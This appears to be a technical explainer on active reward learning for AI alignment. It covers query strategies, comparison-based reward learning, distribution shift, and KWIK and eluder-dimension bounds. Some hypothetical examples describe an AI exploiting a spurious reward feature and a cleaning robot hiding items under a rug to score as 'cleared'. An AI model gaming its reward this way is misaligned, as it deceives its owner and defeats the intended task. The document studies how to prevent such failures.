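| Greedy halving | Correct answers and a way to count survivors | Within a factor of about ln N of the best count | Small classes with a reliable person |
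| Confidence-rated querying (Zhang and Chaudhuri) | A linear program over all survivors | CAL's bound with a smaller quantity in place of θ | High-dimensional problems where computing time is cheap |
| Active Cover | A training program and careful tuning | Accuracy comparable to passive learning, with far fewer labels on some problems | When labelled data from similar tasks is available for tuning |
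| Price and Zhou's algorithm | A list of the rules, a known distribution and β far below ε | Within a factor of order log N of the best count | A few very informative questions and very rare errors |
| Constructed questions | A person who can judge invented situations | A count that grows with log(1/ε) for halfspaces, but not for intervals | When the pool lacks informative situations |
| Region queries | A person who can check a whole region | On the order of d·log n questions for n situations | Rare exceptions in a pool that is easy to describe |
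| Search queries | A person who finds a counterexample if there is one | Few searches, and few labels if each counterexample makes θ small | Rare exceptions, or a class that may be too simple |

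## Turning candidate reward extensions into a query problem

Suppose an AI system earns reward for pictures of faces. In training, every smiling face has the word "happy" printed on it, and every other face has the word "sad". The reward could be for smiles or for the word "happy", and the training pictures fit both. If the system later learns to change the words, it can produce an unsmiling face marked "happy", which earns a high reward if the reward is for the word and none if it is for smiles.

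In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, the AI safety researcher proposes that a system should notice when features that used to go together no longer do, and then generate several candidates for what the reward might mean. The system can then ask a person which one they meant. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from medicine. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, and a police AI trained on that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons.

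A candidate reward extension is a reward function that fits the training evidence and also assigns values in situations the evidence doesn't cover. The cleaning robot's two rewards, one for removing rubbish and one for clearing everything off the floor, are both candidates.

### Where the candidates come from

The number of candidates depends on which features the system treats as separate. Armstrong describes images that show either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could equally well use the upper left curve of one zero, or any of hundreds of other details. Unlabelled images show which of these distinctions matter. If the system encounters a zero above a one, it has to determine whether the top or the bottom digit counts. If two candidates agree on every image in the pool, the system can treat them as one.

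Merker, Walker and Bobu, in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for features whose importance is unclear from a person's demonstrations. In their example, someone shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a table. The cup stays upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which the demonstrator does or doesn't attend to that feature. It then names the features that seem to have had too little attention and requests new demonstrations with those in mind. In a simulation and a study with a real robot arm, these targeted requests recovered the reward better than random ones. The robot can only ask about features on the list of possible features it starts with.

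### From a reward to a classifier

Active learning needs rules that give each situation one of two labels, but a reward gives each outcome a number. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, get from one to the other by using comparisons:

1. Make a pool of pairs of outcomes, (A, B). An outcome can be a single result or a clip of the robot's behaviour, with the reward added up over the clip.
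2. Turn each candidate reward r into a rule that labels a pair 1 if r(B) > r(A), and 0 otherwise.
3. Ask the person whether B is better than A. "Yes" is the label 1, and "no" or "they're equally good" is the label 0.
4. Remove every candidate whose rule gives the other label.

The earlier definitions then apply. The disagreement region is the set of pairs that at least two surviving candidates label differently. A reward's error is the probability that its rule labels a random pair differently from the person.

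In the example with faces, suppose the training reward was 1 for a smiling face marked "happy" and 0 for an unsmiling face marked "sad". The reward might depend on the smile, the word, both together, or either one. The table shows each candidate's label when A is an unsmiling face marked "sad".

| Candidate | B: smiling, marked "sad" | B: unsmiling, marked "happy" |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 1 | 0 |
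| Word | 0 | 1 |
| Both needed | 0 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 |

Each question splits the four candidates evenly, so two answers identify the right one.

The system may need many questions even if each one splits the candidates evenly, because the number of candidates can be enormous. With ten features that are each present or absent, there are 1,024 kinds of picture, and training settles the reward for only two of them. If the reward for each of the others could independently be 0 or 1, there are 2¹⁰²² candidates, and the system needs 1,022 answers. If the reward depends on just one of the ten features, there are only ten candidates, and four answers are enough as long as the pool contains pictures with suitable mixtures of features.

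Many reward-learning methods use a weighted sum of features, which lies between these extremes. Then r(B) − r(A) is the same weighted sum applied to the difference between the two outcomes' features. This makes the rule a halfspace through the origin, so the earlier halfspace results apply directly, with d equal to the number of features.

### Rewards that comparisons can't tell apart

If two rewards rank all outcomes in the same order, each pair gets the same label under both, so no number of comparisons can tell them apart. This doesn't matter if the robot only chooses between outcomes that are certain, because both rewards lead to the same choices.

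It does matter when the robot takes risks. Suppose a cup is on the floor, and two candidates assign these values:

| Outcome | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cup put away | 10 | 10 |
| Cup left on the floor | 6 | 2 |
| Cup broken | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards give the same order. But if the robot has a 50% chance of breaking the cup when it picks it up, trying to put the cup away is worth 5 on average. Under Reward 1 the robot should leave the cup, and under Reward 2 it should try.

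*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows exactly what unlimited data of several kinds would reveal about a reward. Error-free comparisons between sure outcomes reveal only their order, which isn't enough when outcomes depend on chance. Comparisons between gambles also reveal the relative sizes of the values. This leaves mainly the overall scale undetermined, and the scale never affects a choice.

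The robot can ask the owner about gambles directly, such as whether they would rather leave the cup or have the robot try with a 70% chance of success. The owner will accept the risk above some chance of success and refuse it below. If the answers stay reliable near that threshold, binary search finds it to within about 0.001 in ten questions.

Noisy answers can also reveal how much better one outcome is than another. In a common model, people make more mistakes when two outcomes have similar values, and they choose B over A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−D)), where D is B's value minus A's on a suitable scale. A person then chooses the better outcome 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 3. By repeating the question, a learner can estimate the difference, which it couldn't do if the person always chose correctly. Skalse and colleagues point out that this estimate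 depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

### Counting the questions

The number of questions needed can vary widely even when the number of candidates is the same. Here are two ways the cleaning robot could end up with eight candidates.

In the first, the robot doesn't know whether to leave drawings, toys or letters on the floor, and any combination is possible, so there are eight candidates. A question about drawings compares putting a drawing away with leaving it where it is. The answer rules out half the remaining candidates, whatever the answers to the other questions, so three answers identify the right one.

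In the second case, the robot knows that it should tidy everything away, except perhaps one of seven kinds of object. One candidate has no exception, and the other seven each exempt a different kind. This is the star pattern from earlier, with a star number of 7. If the robot asks about one kind at a time, it may need all seven answers.

With 1,024 candidates, the counts are 10 for ten independent yes-or-no matters and up to 1,023 for 1,023 possible exceptions.

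Comparing outcomes that involve several objects can sometimes break up a star pattern, because a reward specifies how much better one outcome is than another as well as which is better. Suppose every candidate gives 1 point for tidying an ordinary object, 0 for leaving any object, and −10 for tidying an object of the protected kind. The robot can ask the owner to compare two versions of the whole floor. In A, it has tidied one object of each of the seven kinds. In B, it has left the first four and tidied the other three.

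If none of those four is protected, A is better by 4 points. If one of them is, B is better by 7, since tidying the four would earn 3 points and lose 10. The answer therefore rules out four of the eight candidates, and two more questions of this kind leave only one.

With 1,023 kinds, the reward sizes limit how many the robot can group together. In a group of ten, the protected kind's −10 outweighs the 9 points from the others, but in a group of eleven the two cancel out. The robot can still go through the kinds in groups of ten and then search within the group that contains the exception. This takes at most 106 questions, about a tenth of the original number, but the owner has to consider up to ten objects at once. The method also relies on the candidates having the right reward sizes. If the protected kind mattered less than the robot assumed, the owner might truthfully choose A even though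 that kind was in the group.

### Finding out which count applies

A designer can usually predict the number of questions before the owner answers any. Each candidate is a program, so the designer can compute its label for every pair in the pool:

1. Make a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each pair. For 1,024 candidates and 10,000 pairs, this takes about ten million comparisons, which a computer can do quickly.
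2. Merge candidates with identical rows, because no question in this pool can separate them.
3. For each pair, count the candidates that give the less common label.
4. Take each candidate in turn as the true one, run greedy halving with its answers, and record how many questions it takes.

With eight candidates, three questions may be enough if the best pair splits them four to four. If every pair splits them seven to one, the robot may need seven. The simulation in step 4 is necessary because later splits may be uneven even when the first is even. For example, the first question could divide 1,024 candidates into two halves, each containing one candidate and 511 others that each differ from it on a different question. The robot would then need up to 512 answers, including the first.

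The simulation also shows how much a better strategy could help. By Dasgupta's bound, greedy halving on 1,024 candidates needs at most about seven times as many questions as the best strategy. If greedy halving needs 1,023 questions, no strategy using the same pool can guarantee fewer than about 150. To get below that, the designer has to change the pool, the kind of question or the candidates.

### Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting

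Neural networks can represent far too many rewards to list, so Xie and colleagues' method, Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting, keeps a small sample of the rewards that fit the answers so far. In each round, it collects pairs of clips on which these rewards disagree, asks a person to compare the clips in each pair, and removes the rewards that don't fit the new answers.

Their main theorem bounds the number of comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, every remaining reward has error at most ε after a number of comparisons of order

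θ · (d log θ + log(log(1/ε)/δ)) · log(1/ε).

This is essentially CAL's bound, with pairs of clips as the situations. The proof uses the same halving argument, with a batch of answers in each round. It assumes that every answer is correct and that the initial set contains a reward that matches the person's answers.

The tested version chooses pairs differently from the one in the theorem. It keeps a sample of 16 reward networks, generates clips by planning with their average, and queries a pair only if at least five of the networks disagree with the rest. This is closer to greedy halving than to CAL. The proof requires pairs drawn at random from the disagreement region, so it doesn't cover this method.

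The bound would also be very large for their networks, because VC dimension typically grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, and each network has more than 131,000. Yet the experiments used 300 to 1,500 comparisons per task, so the theorem can't explain why so few were enough.

#### Allowing for wrong answers

As with CAL, a single wrong answer permanently removes the true reward. To prevent this, the user sets a tolerance, the largest share of answers in a batch that might be wrong. With batches of ten and a tolerance of 20%, a reward survives if it matches at least eight of the ten answers, so the true reward survives as long as no batch has more than two wrong answers. Xie and colleagues prove this but give no bound on the number of comparisons needed when the tolerance is above zero. They expect a higher tolerance to require more comparisons, since each batch removes fewer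 rewards.

The limit is strict because it applies to every batch. If the person makes independent mistakes 20% of the time, a batch of ten has more than two wrong answers about 32% of the time. Over 50 batches, the method would almost certainly remove the true reward at some point. The remaining rewards might still be good approximations, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

#### Results on simulated robots

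The experiments used six simulated robot tasks, with a program in place of the person. The program compared clips using the true reward, and the experimenters flipped some of its answers. The baseline was a standard method that trains three networks on all the answers so far, using the noise model described above. The table gives average scores on three tasks over five runs, with the tolerance equal to the actual error rate. The second column gives the score when the robot planned with the true reward.

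| Task | True reward | Standard, no errors | Batch cutting, no errors | Standard, 30% wrong | Batch cutting, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 148.6 | 143.3 | 137.8 | 42.8 | 111.3 |
| Walking on two legs | 472.9 | 444.4 | 459.4 | 277.0 | 417.2 |
| Humanoid standing up | 210.1 | 107.0 | 134.7 | 69.3 | 106.5 |

With correct answers, the two methods score about the same on the first two tasks, and batch cutting leads on the third. It leads by much more when 30% of the answers are wrong. On the walking task, these errors lower its score by about 9%, compared with 38% for the standard method.

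The standard method also chose its questions by disagreement, so these results mostly test how each method learns from the answers. The evidence that choosing questions this way helps comes from a separate test on the walking task, where the learner improved faster when it required more disagreement before asking. In another test on that task, with 20% of answers wrong, a tolerance of zero hurt performance badly, while a tolerance of 30% made little difference. Setting the tolerance too high therefore seems safer than setting it too low.

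### Disagreements that don't affect decisions

Two rewards can differ widely and still recommend the same policy. Suppose the robot finds a drawing and has three options:

| Option | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Put it on the table | 10 | 10 |
| Leave it on the floor | 9 | 0 |
| Throw it away | 0 | 9 |

The rewards differ by 9 points on two of the three options and rank those two in opposite orders. CAL would therefore query the owner on whether they would rather have the drawing left or thrown away. But the robot will put the drawing on the table if it can, whatever the owner answers. With ten options, finding the complete order takes at least 22 comparisons, while finding the best option takes nine.

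The difference can also involve every step the robot takes. Suppose a second reward adds 100 points whenever the robot enters the kitchen and subtracts 100 whenever it leaves. If the robot starts and ends each day at its charging dock in the hall, the extra points cancel out, and the best way to spend the day stays the same. This is a simple case of potential shaping, which Skalse and colleagues note always preserves the set of best policies.

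Comparing whole days can't separate these two rewards, but comparing short clips can, because a clip that ends in the kitchen keeps its 100 points. A learner that compares clips, as Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting does, could waste questions on a difference that never affects what the robot should do.

One way to avoid this is to ask what the robot should do. Melo and Lopes, in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn each candidate reward into a rule that gives the best action in each situation. A person answers by naming or demonstrating an action. If two rewards recommend the same actions everywhere, the learner can drop one and add its probability to the other's. The learner then searches the remaining candidates with a version of greedy halving. Under suitable conditions, its chance of choosing the wrong candidate falls exponentially with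 the number of answers.

#### Asking about regret

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) also takes the size of a mistake into account. Its learner starts with probabilities for the possible reward functions and updates them after each expert demonstration. It aims for a policy whose regret, the average reward it loses compared with the best policy, is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

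For each state and alternative action, the learner considers whether its current choice is at least as good as the alternative, slightly worse, or worse by more than a set limit. It then requests a demonstration from the state where it expects to learn most about which category applies. It ignores differences between rewards that don't change the category.

The paper illustrates the advantage with two states. In the first, one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the other is worth 1, so the first action is always better. In the second, each action could be worth 2 or 3, so either could be better. An earlier method queries the expert in the state where its estimate of how often the expert would choose each action is most uncertain. It scores the first state 1.0 and the second 0.86, so it queries the first, where the answer can't change the robot's choice.

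In a simulated grid of 100 squares with random rewards and two possible starting squares, the best version of the regret-based method had no regret left after 50 demonstrations of single actions. A method for learning the reward itself did clearly worse. The best version gave more weight to squares the policy visits often, and without that weighting the advantage disappeared. On a smaller grid where the robot could start anywhere, the two approaches worked about equally well. The benefit seems to depend on how much of the environment the robot can safely ignore.

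Bajgar and colleagues also prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations for the unweighted version, assuming that the expert makes mistakes in a known way. The bound is far too loose for planning, since it exceeds a trillion demonstrations for 100 states, four actions, a discount rate of 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1.

#### When near-ties use up the questions

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim instead to predict the better option in every pair in the pool. They have language models in mind, where people compare two responses to the same prompt. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and people make more mistakes when the two responses are close in value.

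A pair's margin is the difference between its two rewards. The learner keeps a confidence interval for each margin and needs to ask about a pair only until its interval excludes zero, however wide or narrow that interval is. Many earlier methods use only the width.

The number of questions depends mainly on

ρ* = min over λ of max over z of V(z, λ)/m(z)²,

where λ is the share of questions the learner gives to each pair, m(z) is the margin of pair z, and V(z, λ) is the variance of the estimated margin, scaled to one question. The hardest pair sets the cost, and halving its margin quadruples its term. The bound is instance-dependent, meaning that it is small when the particular problem is easy instead of always allowing for the worst case.

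Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method that works reliably on all problems of this kind. Ignoring logarithms, their main term is within a constant factor of that bound. The factor is about 1.2 if people choose the better response in the clearest pair at most 88% of the time, and about 19 if that limit is 99.3%.

They also give a simpler rule, which selects the pair with the largest value of interval half-width minus absolute estimated margin. In their example, each of d pairs depends on a separate feature. All but one have a margin of 1, and the last has a small margin, ε. Selecting pairs by uncertainty alone takes on the order of d/ε² questions, while the new rule takes about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.01, that is roughly a million questions compared with 10,100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

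About 10,000 of those 10,100 questions go to the closest pair, where choosing the wrong response would lose only 0.01. A learner that tolerated regret of 0.02 could skip them. Zhao and Jun reject such a measure because a reward model can identify the best of three responses and still put the other two in the wrong order. Their concern is reasonable if the reward will guide further training, where the best response may not be among the options. It matters less for a robot that uses the reward only to choose between options it already has. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

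Considering regret also changes how many questions are worth asking about the 1,023 possible exceptions. Suppose all kinds of object are equally common and the robot tidies everything without asking. If one kind is protected, the robot loses 10 points on about one object in 1,023, an average of 0.01 points per object, and earns 1 point on nearly all the others. Avoiding such a small loss would hardly justify asking the owner a thousand questions.

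If the penalty for putting away the protected kind were 10,000 points instead, the robot would lose about 10 points per object, so it should certainly ask. It could then put hundreds of kinds in one comparison, because a single protected object would outweigh all the rest. Ten comparisons would be enough, provided the owner could spot the one protected object among as many as 512.

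## When the guarantee does not cover the situations an agent will face

Every label count so far assumes the robot will later meet the same mix of situations as in its pool. If the pool comes from the training homes, where everything on the floor was rubbish, CAL stops without requesting any labels and may return either the reward for removing rubbish or the reward for clearing the floor. Suppose 10% of the items in the owner's home are drawings and 20% are toys. The two rewards differ on all of these, so if CAL returns the wrong one, the robot mishandles 30% of the items.

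A larger pool from the training homes doesn't help, because it would still contain no drawings or toys. If no group of situations is more than M times as common in the new home as in the pool, an error of ε can grow to at most Mε. With ε = 0.001 and M = 10, the error is at most 0.01. But drawings and toys had probability zero in training, so no value of M covers them.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), repeats a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. His laboratory had prepared microscope slides of different types of bug on different days. A classifier learned to tell the bugs apart very accurately, but it used the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied from day to day.

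Drawing the pool from the new setting fixes this and takes no extra labels. Nine random items from the owner's home have a 96% chance of including at least one drawing or toy, and one answer about it is enough to decide between the two rewards. For the bugs, the pool could come from a day when the laboratory prepared several types.

### Learning for several homes at once

A robot that will work in many homes needs a pool from each. In *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, Zhang and Zhou (2025) study this problem with k distributions and judge a rule by its error on the distribution where it does worst. A guarantee for the worst home also covers any mixture of the k homes, since the error on a mixture is a weighted average of the errors on the individual homes, but it doesn't cover a home that differs from all of them.

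One approach is to combine the pools and aim for an average error of ε/k, because no single home can then have an error above ε. But the disagreement coefficient of the combined pool can be k times the largest coefficient of any single home. Zhang and Zhou's algorithm instead keeps one version space and reduces the error in all the homes together, round by round. If β is at most ε/100, its label count is of order

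(d + k) · θ · log(1/ε),

where θ is now the largest coefficient among the homes. An earlier method had dk in place of d + k. With d = 10 and 20 homes, this reduces the factor from 200 to 30.

A lower bound of order kθ also holds for learners that return a rule from the class, if the class's star number is at least kθ. In the hard case, each home has about θ situations that occur in no other home, and any of them might be an exception. Labels from one home give no information about the others, so the learner needs labels for a constant fraction of all kθ situations. For 20 homes and θ = 8, this is on the order of 160 labels.

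Covering extra homes takes far fewer labels if the class has a small star number. For example, if the same bin threshold applies in every home, an answer from any home narrows the range of possible thresholds for all of them.

When no rule is perfect, the learner may also have to ask about situations on which all the rules agree. Suppose two rules, A and B, have these error rates in two homes:

| | Rule A | Rule B |
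|---|---|---|
| Home 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Home 2, where the rules differ | 0.05 | 0 |
| Home 2, where they agree | c | c |

If c = 0.02, rule A is better, because its worst error is 0.07 and B's is 0.10. If c = 0.09, rule B is better, because A's worst error is 0.14 and B's is still 0.10. The robot has to measure the shared mistakes because they determine which home is the worst. They would cancel out of the comparison if there were only one home.

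Zhang and Zhou show that this takes on the order of kβ/ε² labels when β is at least 8ε and the learner must return a rule from the class. With 20 homes, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is 20,000 labels, ignoring constants. Passive learning needs about 33,000 for d = 10, so active learning loses most of its advantage.

### Situations the agent brings about

Even a pool from the right home covers only what the robot comes across, but the robot's plans can create situations that would otherwise be rare. Suppose that in one pool situation in a thousand, the robot could push something under a rug. One candidate reward counts the item as cleared and the other doesn't. With ε = 0.001, CAL may stop before it has requested a label for any of these situations.

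The robot then compares several plans and carries out the one with the highest reward. If hiding things takes less effort than putting them away, the reward that counts hidden items as cleared will be highest for a plan that uses the rug, whenever the robot has one to compare. The table shows how often this happens if each plan independently has a 0.001 chance of using the rug.

| Plans compared | Chance that at least one uses the rug |
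|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% |

A disagreement that was almost absent from the pool can therefore affect nearly everything the robot does. To keep the chance that it appears among 10,000 plans below 1%, its probability per plan must be at most about one in a million. Exponential savings help here because, for thresholds, binary search needs only about ten more questions to reduce ε from 0.001 to 0.000001, although the pool has to be a thousand times larger. But a robot that searches directly for the best plan, instead of sampling plans at random, may find the rug no matter how small ε is.

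Other people can also respond to the system by changing the situations it faces. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an army that disguises its tanks once it learns that the enemy is using a classifier. Spammers already rewrite their messages to get past filters.

One response is to ask about the situations the agent's own behaviour leads to. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning* (2025) does this for robots that learn by copying an expert. As the robot acts, it drifts into states the expert rarely visited, where its errors can build up. The method queries the expert about states the robot has visited that are under-represented in the labelled data. On simulated robot tasks, it matched or exceeded the expert's reward with up to 96% fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels the states the learner visits.

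This works if the robot can safely visit a new state once before it learns what to do there. If the first visit could cause serious harm, the robot has to ask beforehand. Bajgar and colleagues note that risky situations may be rare in ordinary demonstrations, which is a reason to ask about them deliberately. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises the possibility of applying methods like online training to candidate actions before the system takes any of them. In the example, the robot would ask about the rug when a plan first includes it.

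### When the true reward is missing

Suppose the owner wants the robot to put toys away but leave drawings where they are. Neither of the robot's two rewards matches this preference, even if the pool comes from the owner's home.

A learner that assumes noise-free answers, such as CAL, chooses between the candidates using only the first disputed item. Two times out of three that item is a toy, and the owner's answer removes the reward for rubbish. The robot then clears the floor and is wrong about all the drawings, an error of 0.10. Otherwise the item is a drawing, and the robot keeps the reward for rubbish, with an error of 0.20. In both cases only one candidate is left, so the robot reports an error of zero.

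An agnostic learner compares the two rewards on items where they disagree. The reward for clearing the floor is wrong on about a third of them, and the reward for rubbish on about two thirds. About 25 answers are enough to find the better one with 95% confidence. The learner returns the reward for clearing the floor, whose error of 0.10 is the lowest in the class. This meets the guarantee, but the robot will still put away every drawing. About eight of the 25 answers contradict the returned reward, which should alert the designers that a candidate is missing.

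The designers could add more candidates, but a class broad enough to contain the true reward may be very hard to split, like the class in the face example that needed a separate answer for every kind of picture. A class with only a few simple candidates takes few questions to split, but is much more likely to leave out the true reward. Most of the difficulty is in finding a class that is both general and easy to split.

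MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from 2016, takes it for granted that no realistic class contains a perfect model of the world, because the learner has to be able to store its hypotheses. It describes a weaker assumption, called a grain of truth. The learner starts with a probability Q(f) for each possible way f of labelling the situations. If P(f) is the unknown correct probability, the assumption is that

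Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every f.

Q can then be mostly wrong, as long as a share 1/k of it is right. For any sequence of answers, the probability under Q is at least 1/k of the probability under P. With k = 1,000, the learner's total prediction loss is therefore at most about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000) more than if it had known P from the start. (One bit is the loss from giving the correct answer a probability of ½.) This limits how many bad predictions the learner makes, but a single one could still do serious harm. The talk reports early results suggesting that a learner can avoid catastrophes under this assumption in at least some settings.

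### Predicting correctly or asking, in any order

An agent that influences what it sees needs a guarantee that holds in whatever order situations arise. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines such a guarantee, called KWIK learning.

Their first example shows how an agent can prevent itself from learning. The agent travels repeatedly to the same destination by one of three paths. Each section of a path has a cost, which is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent doesn't know the weights. It tries the middle path, which has a total cost of 13. It then finds weights that fit everything it has seen and predict a cost of 14 for each of the other paths, so it takes the middle path every time and never discovers that the top one has a cost of only 12.

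A KWIK learner works out which costs its evidence determines. The costs on the middle path determine the cost of the bottom path, which is 14. But the top path contains a section whose cost could still be anything, so the learner detects that it needs more information.

The formal definition is a game with four rules:

1. The environment picks a correct rule from the class, and then presents situations one at a time in any order it likes.
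2. For each situation, the learner either predicts the answer or says "I don't know".
3. Every prediction must be within ε of the correct answer. One bad prediction loses the game.
4. After an "I don't know", the learner observes the answer, which may be noisy.

The learner must lose with probability at most δ, and there must be a fixed limit on how often it says "I don't know".

If the class H is finite and the answers are noise-free, CAL's disagreement test alone limits the number of questions to |H| − 1, because each answer removes at least one rule and never removes the correct one.

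Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar and its regular customers. One customer, the troublemaker, starts a fight on every visit unless a second customer, the peacemaker, is also there. The owner wants to predict which groups of customers will fight. With ten customers there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so 89 questions are always enough.

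Unlike CAL, a KWIK learner never stops testing whether the surviving rules disagree. Most of these tests require no labels, because the rules agree. If a drawing first appears after a million pieces of rubbish, or a plan involves the rug for the first time, the learner still requests a label.

An infinite class can also have a finite limit if the answers are numbers. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of d features and the owner can state its exact value for any outcome. A KWIK learner then needs at most d answers, whatever order the outcomes arrive in, because it can calculate the value of any outcome whose features are a linear combination of those of earlier outcomes. But people can rarely give exact scores. For noisy scores, Li and colleagues report a bound that grows as d³/ε⁴, which is ten million for d = 10 and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

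Like CAL, a KWIK learner needs the correct rule to be in its class, and with yes-or-no answers it can't detect when that rule is missing. If the answers are numbers, the owner may give one that no surviving rule predicts, which shows that the class is too narrow.

### Thresholds in an adverse order

For the 1,000 bins in the first section, binary search took ten questions, and CAL took about 14 when the bins arrived in random order. But if every bin is below the threshold and the bins arrive from emptiest to fullest, the robot has to ask about all 1,000. Each time the owner says to leave a bin, the answer settles only emptier bins, and the next one is fuller.

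If levels can take any value, there is no limit on how many questions the robot may have to ask. With a threshold of 60%, the bins could arrive at 59%, 59.9%, 59.99% and so on. Each answer leaves the next bin unsettled, so a robot that is not allowed to guess has to keep asking. A random pool would almost never contain such a sequence.

The eluder dimension measures how long this can go on. It is the length of the longest sequence of situations in which each label is still undetermined by the labels before it. More exactly, the sequence x₁, …, xₙ needs a central rule h and, for each i, a rule hᵢ with

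hᵢ(xᵢ) ≠ h(xᵢ), and hᵢ(xⱼ) = h(xⱼ) for every j < i.

The star number has a stricter condition, because hᵢ must also agree with h on the situations after xᵢ. Every star pattern therefore meets the condition for the eluder dimension, so the eluder dimension is never smaller than the star number. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) shows that it can be larger by any amount. For thresholds on a continuous line, the star number is 2 and the eluder dimension is infinite.

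Hanneke (2024) proves in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension* that for a class of N rules with yes-or-no answers, the eluder dimension lies between log₂ N and N − 1. One can build a sequence at least as long as the lower bound by repeatedly choosing a situation on which the remaining rules disagree and giving it the majority answer. Each answer keeps at least half of the remaining rules, so narrowing them to one takes at least log₂ N questions.

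With eight candidates, the eluder dimension is between 3 and 7. If the robot asks about one kind of object at a time, the dimension is 3 for the previous section's case with three independent choices and 7 for its case with seven possible exceptions.

Hanneke also proves that every infinite class with yes-or-no answers has an infinite sequence of this kind. For such classes, such as all thresholds or all halfspaces on continuous data, no learner can guarantee both zero mistakes and a limited number of questions in every order. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways this can happen. A class may allow unlimited separate exceptions, which gives it an infinite star number, or it may contain unlimited threshold-like patterns.

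Finite precision makes the number finite, but it may still be too large to be useful. Each of Xie and colleagues' reward networks has about 131,000 weights. If the computer stores each weight as a 32-bit number and most settings of the weights give different rules, log₂ N is about 4.2 million. The worst order would then require at least that many questions.

A learner that predicts numbers can do better by accepting small errors. For rewards scaled between 0 and 1, Hanneke shows that a version of the eluder dimension with a tolerance is finite if a finite list of functions can approximate every reward in the class closely enough in every situation. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) uses such a version to measure the complexity of a reward class. Tolerating small errors doesn't help with thresholds, because two different thresholds give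 opposite labels to any bin between them.

A known distribution can make the problem much easier. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) explains that a version of the disagreement coefficient is never larger than the corresponding eluder dimension, apart from constants and the dependence on accuracy, and can be far smaller because it takes the distribution into account.

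### Allowing a few mistakes

The worst-case number of questions falls sharply if the learner may make even one mistake. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum study this in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* for learners that find out the correct answer after every prediction.

With 1,024 candidates and one mistake allowed, the learner asks only if at least 32 of the remaining candidates give the less common answer. Otherwise it predicts the more common answer. Each question removes at least 32 candidates, so the learner can ask at most about 32 times before its first mistake. A mistake leaves fewer than 32 candidates, and the learner can then finish without guessing in at most 30 more questions. Adjusting the cut-off as it goes lowers the total number of questions from about 60 to about 45.

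| Mistakes allowed | Most questions needed, 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | about 45 |
| 3 | about 23 |
| 10 | 0 |

In the last row, the learner always follows the majority, so every mistake removes at least half of the candidates. For a robot that sorts magazines, allowing one mistake to avoid nearly a thousand questions is clearly worthwhile. The trade isn't worthwhile if the mistake could be irreversible, because the method doesn't control which prediction will be wrong.

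### An apprentice that acts only when it is sure

*Reliable Active Apprenticeship Learning* (Hanneke, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the strict version, which allows no mistakes, to an agent that acts in an unknown environment. An unknown optimal policy from a known class determines the correct action in each state. In any state, the agent can ask an expert for the best action. An agent is reliable if every action it takes without asking is guaranteed to be optimal.

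They prove that the eluder dimension of the policy class exactly characterizes the smallest possible number of questions. If the agent asks only when the surviving policies recommend different actions, the earlier answers never determine the right action in a state it asks about, so these states form the kind of sequence whose maximum length the eluder dimension measures. An environment could also lead the agent through the longest such sequence, where skipping a question would mean guessing.

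Li and colleagues asked in 2008 whether some "dimension" of a class could predict its KWIK bound. The same reasoning shows that the eluder dimension predicts this bound when answers are yes-or-no and noise-free.

For a robot with 1,024 candidate policies, the limit is therefore between 10 and 1,023 questions over its whole working life, depending on the policy class. This limit holds in every home and in whatever situations the robot's own actions lead to, provided the correct policy is one of the 1,024.

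The paper also covers experts who sometimes give wrong answers, under Massart and Tsybakov noise, and its strategies ask close to the smallest possible number of questions. Noise can greatly increase the number of answers needed when the agent may face many questions. If the expert is wrong 10% of the time, asking each question seven times was enough for the ten questions in the earlier binary search. For 1,000 questions, the agent needs to ask each one about 15 times to be equally confident, which takes about 15,000 answers in the worst case.

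### Inductive ambiguity identification

Taylor and colleagues call the general problem inductive ambiguity identification. A system should detect when its training data doesn't settle how to classify a new case, and should query the user only when necessary. Their main example is a fable about a neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks came from sunny days and all the photographs of American tanks from cloudy days, so the network had learned to judge brightness. A better system would have detected that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days.

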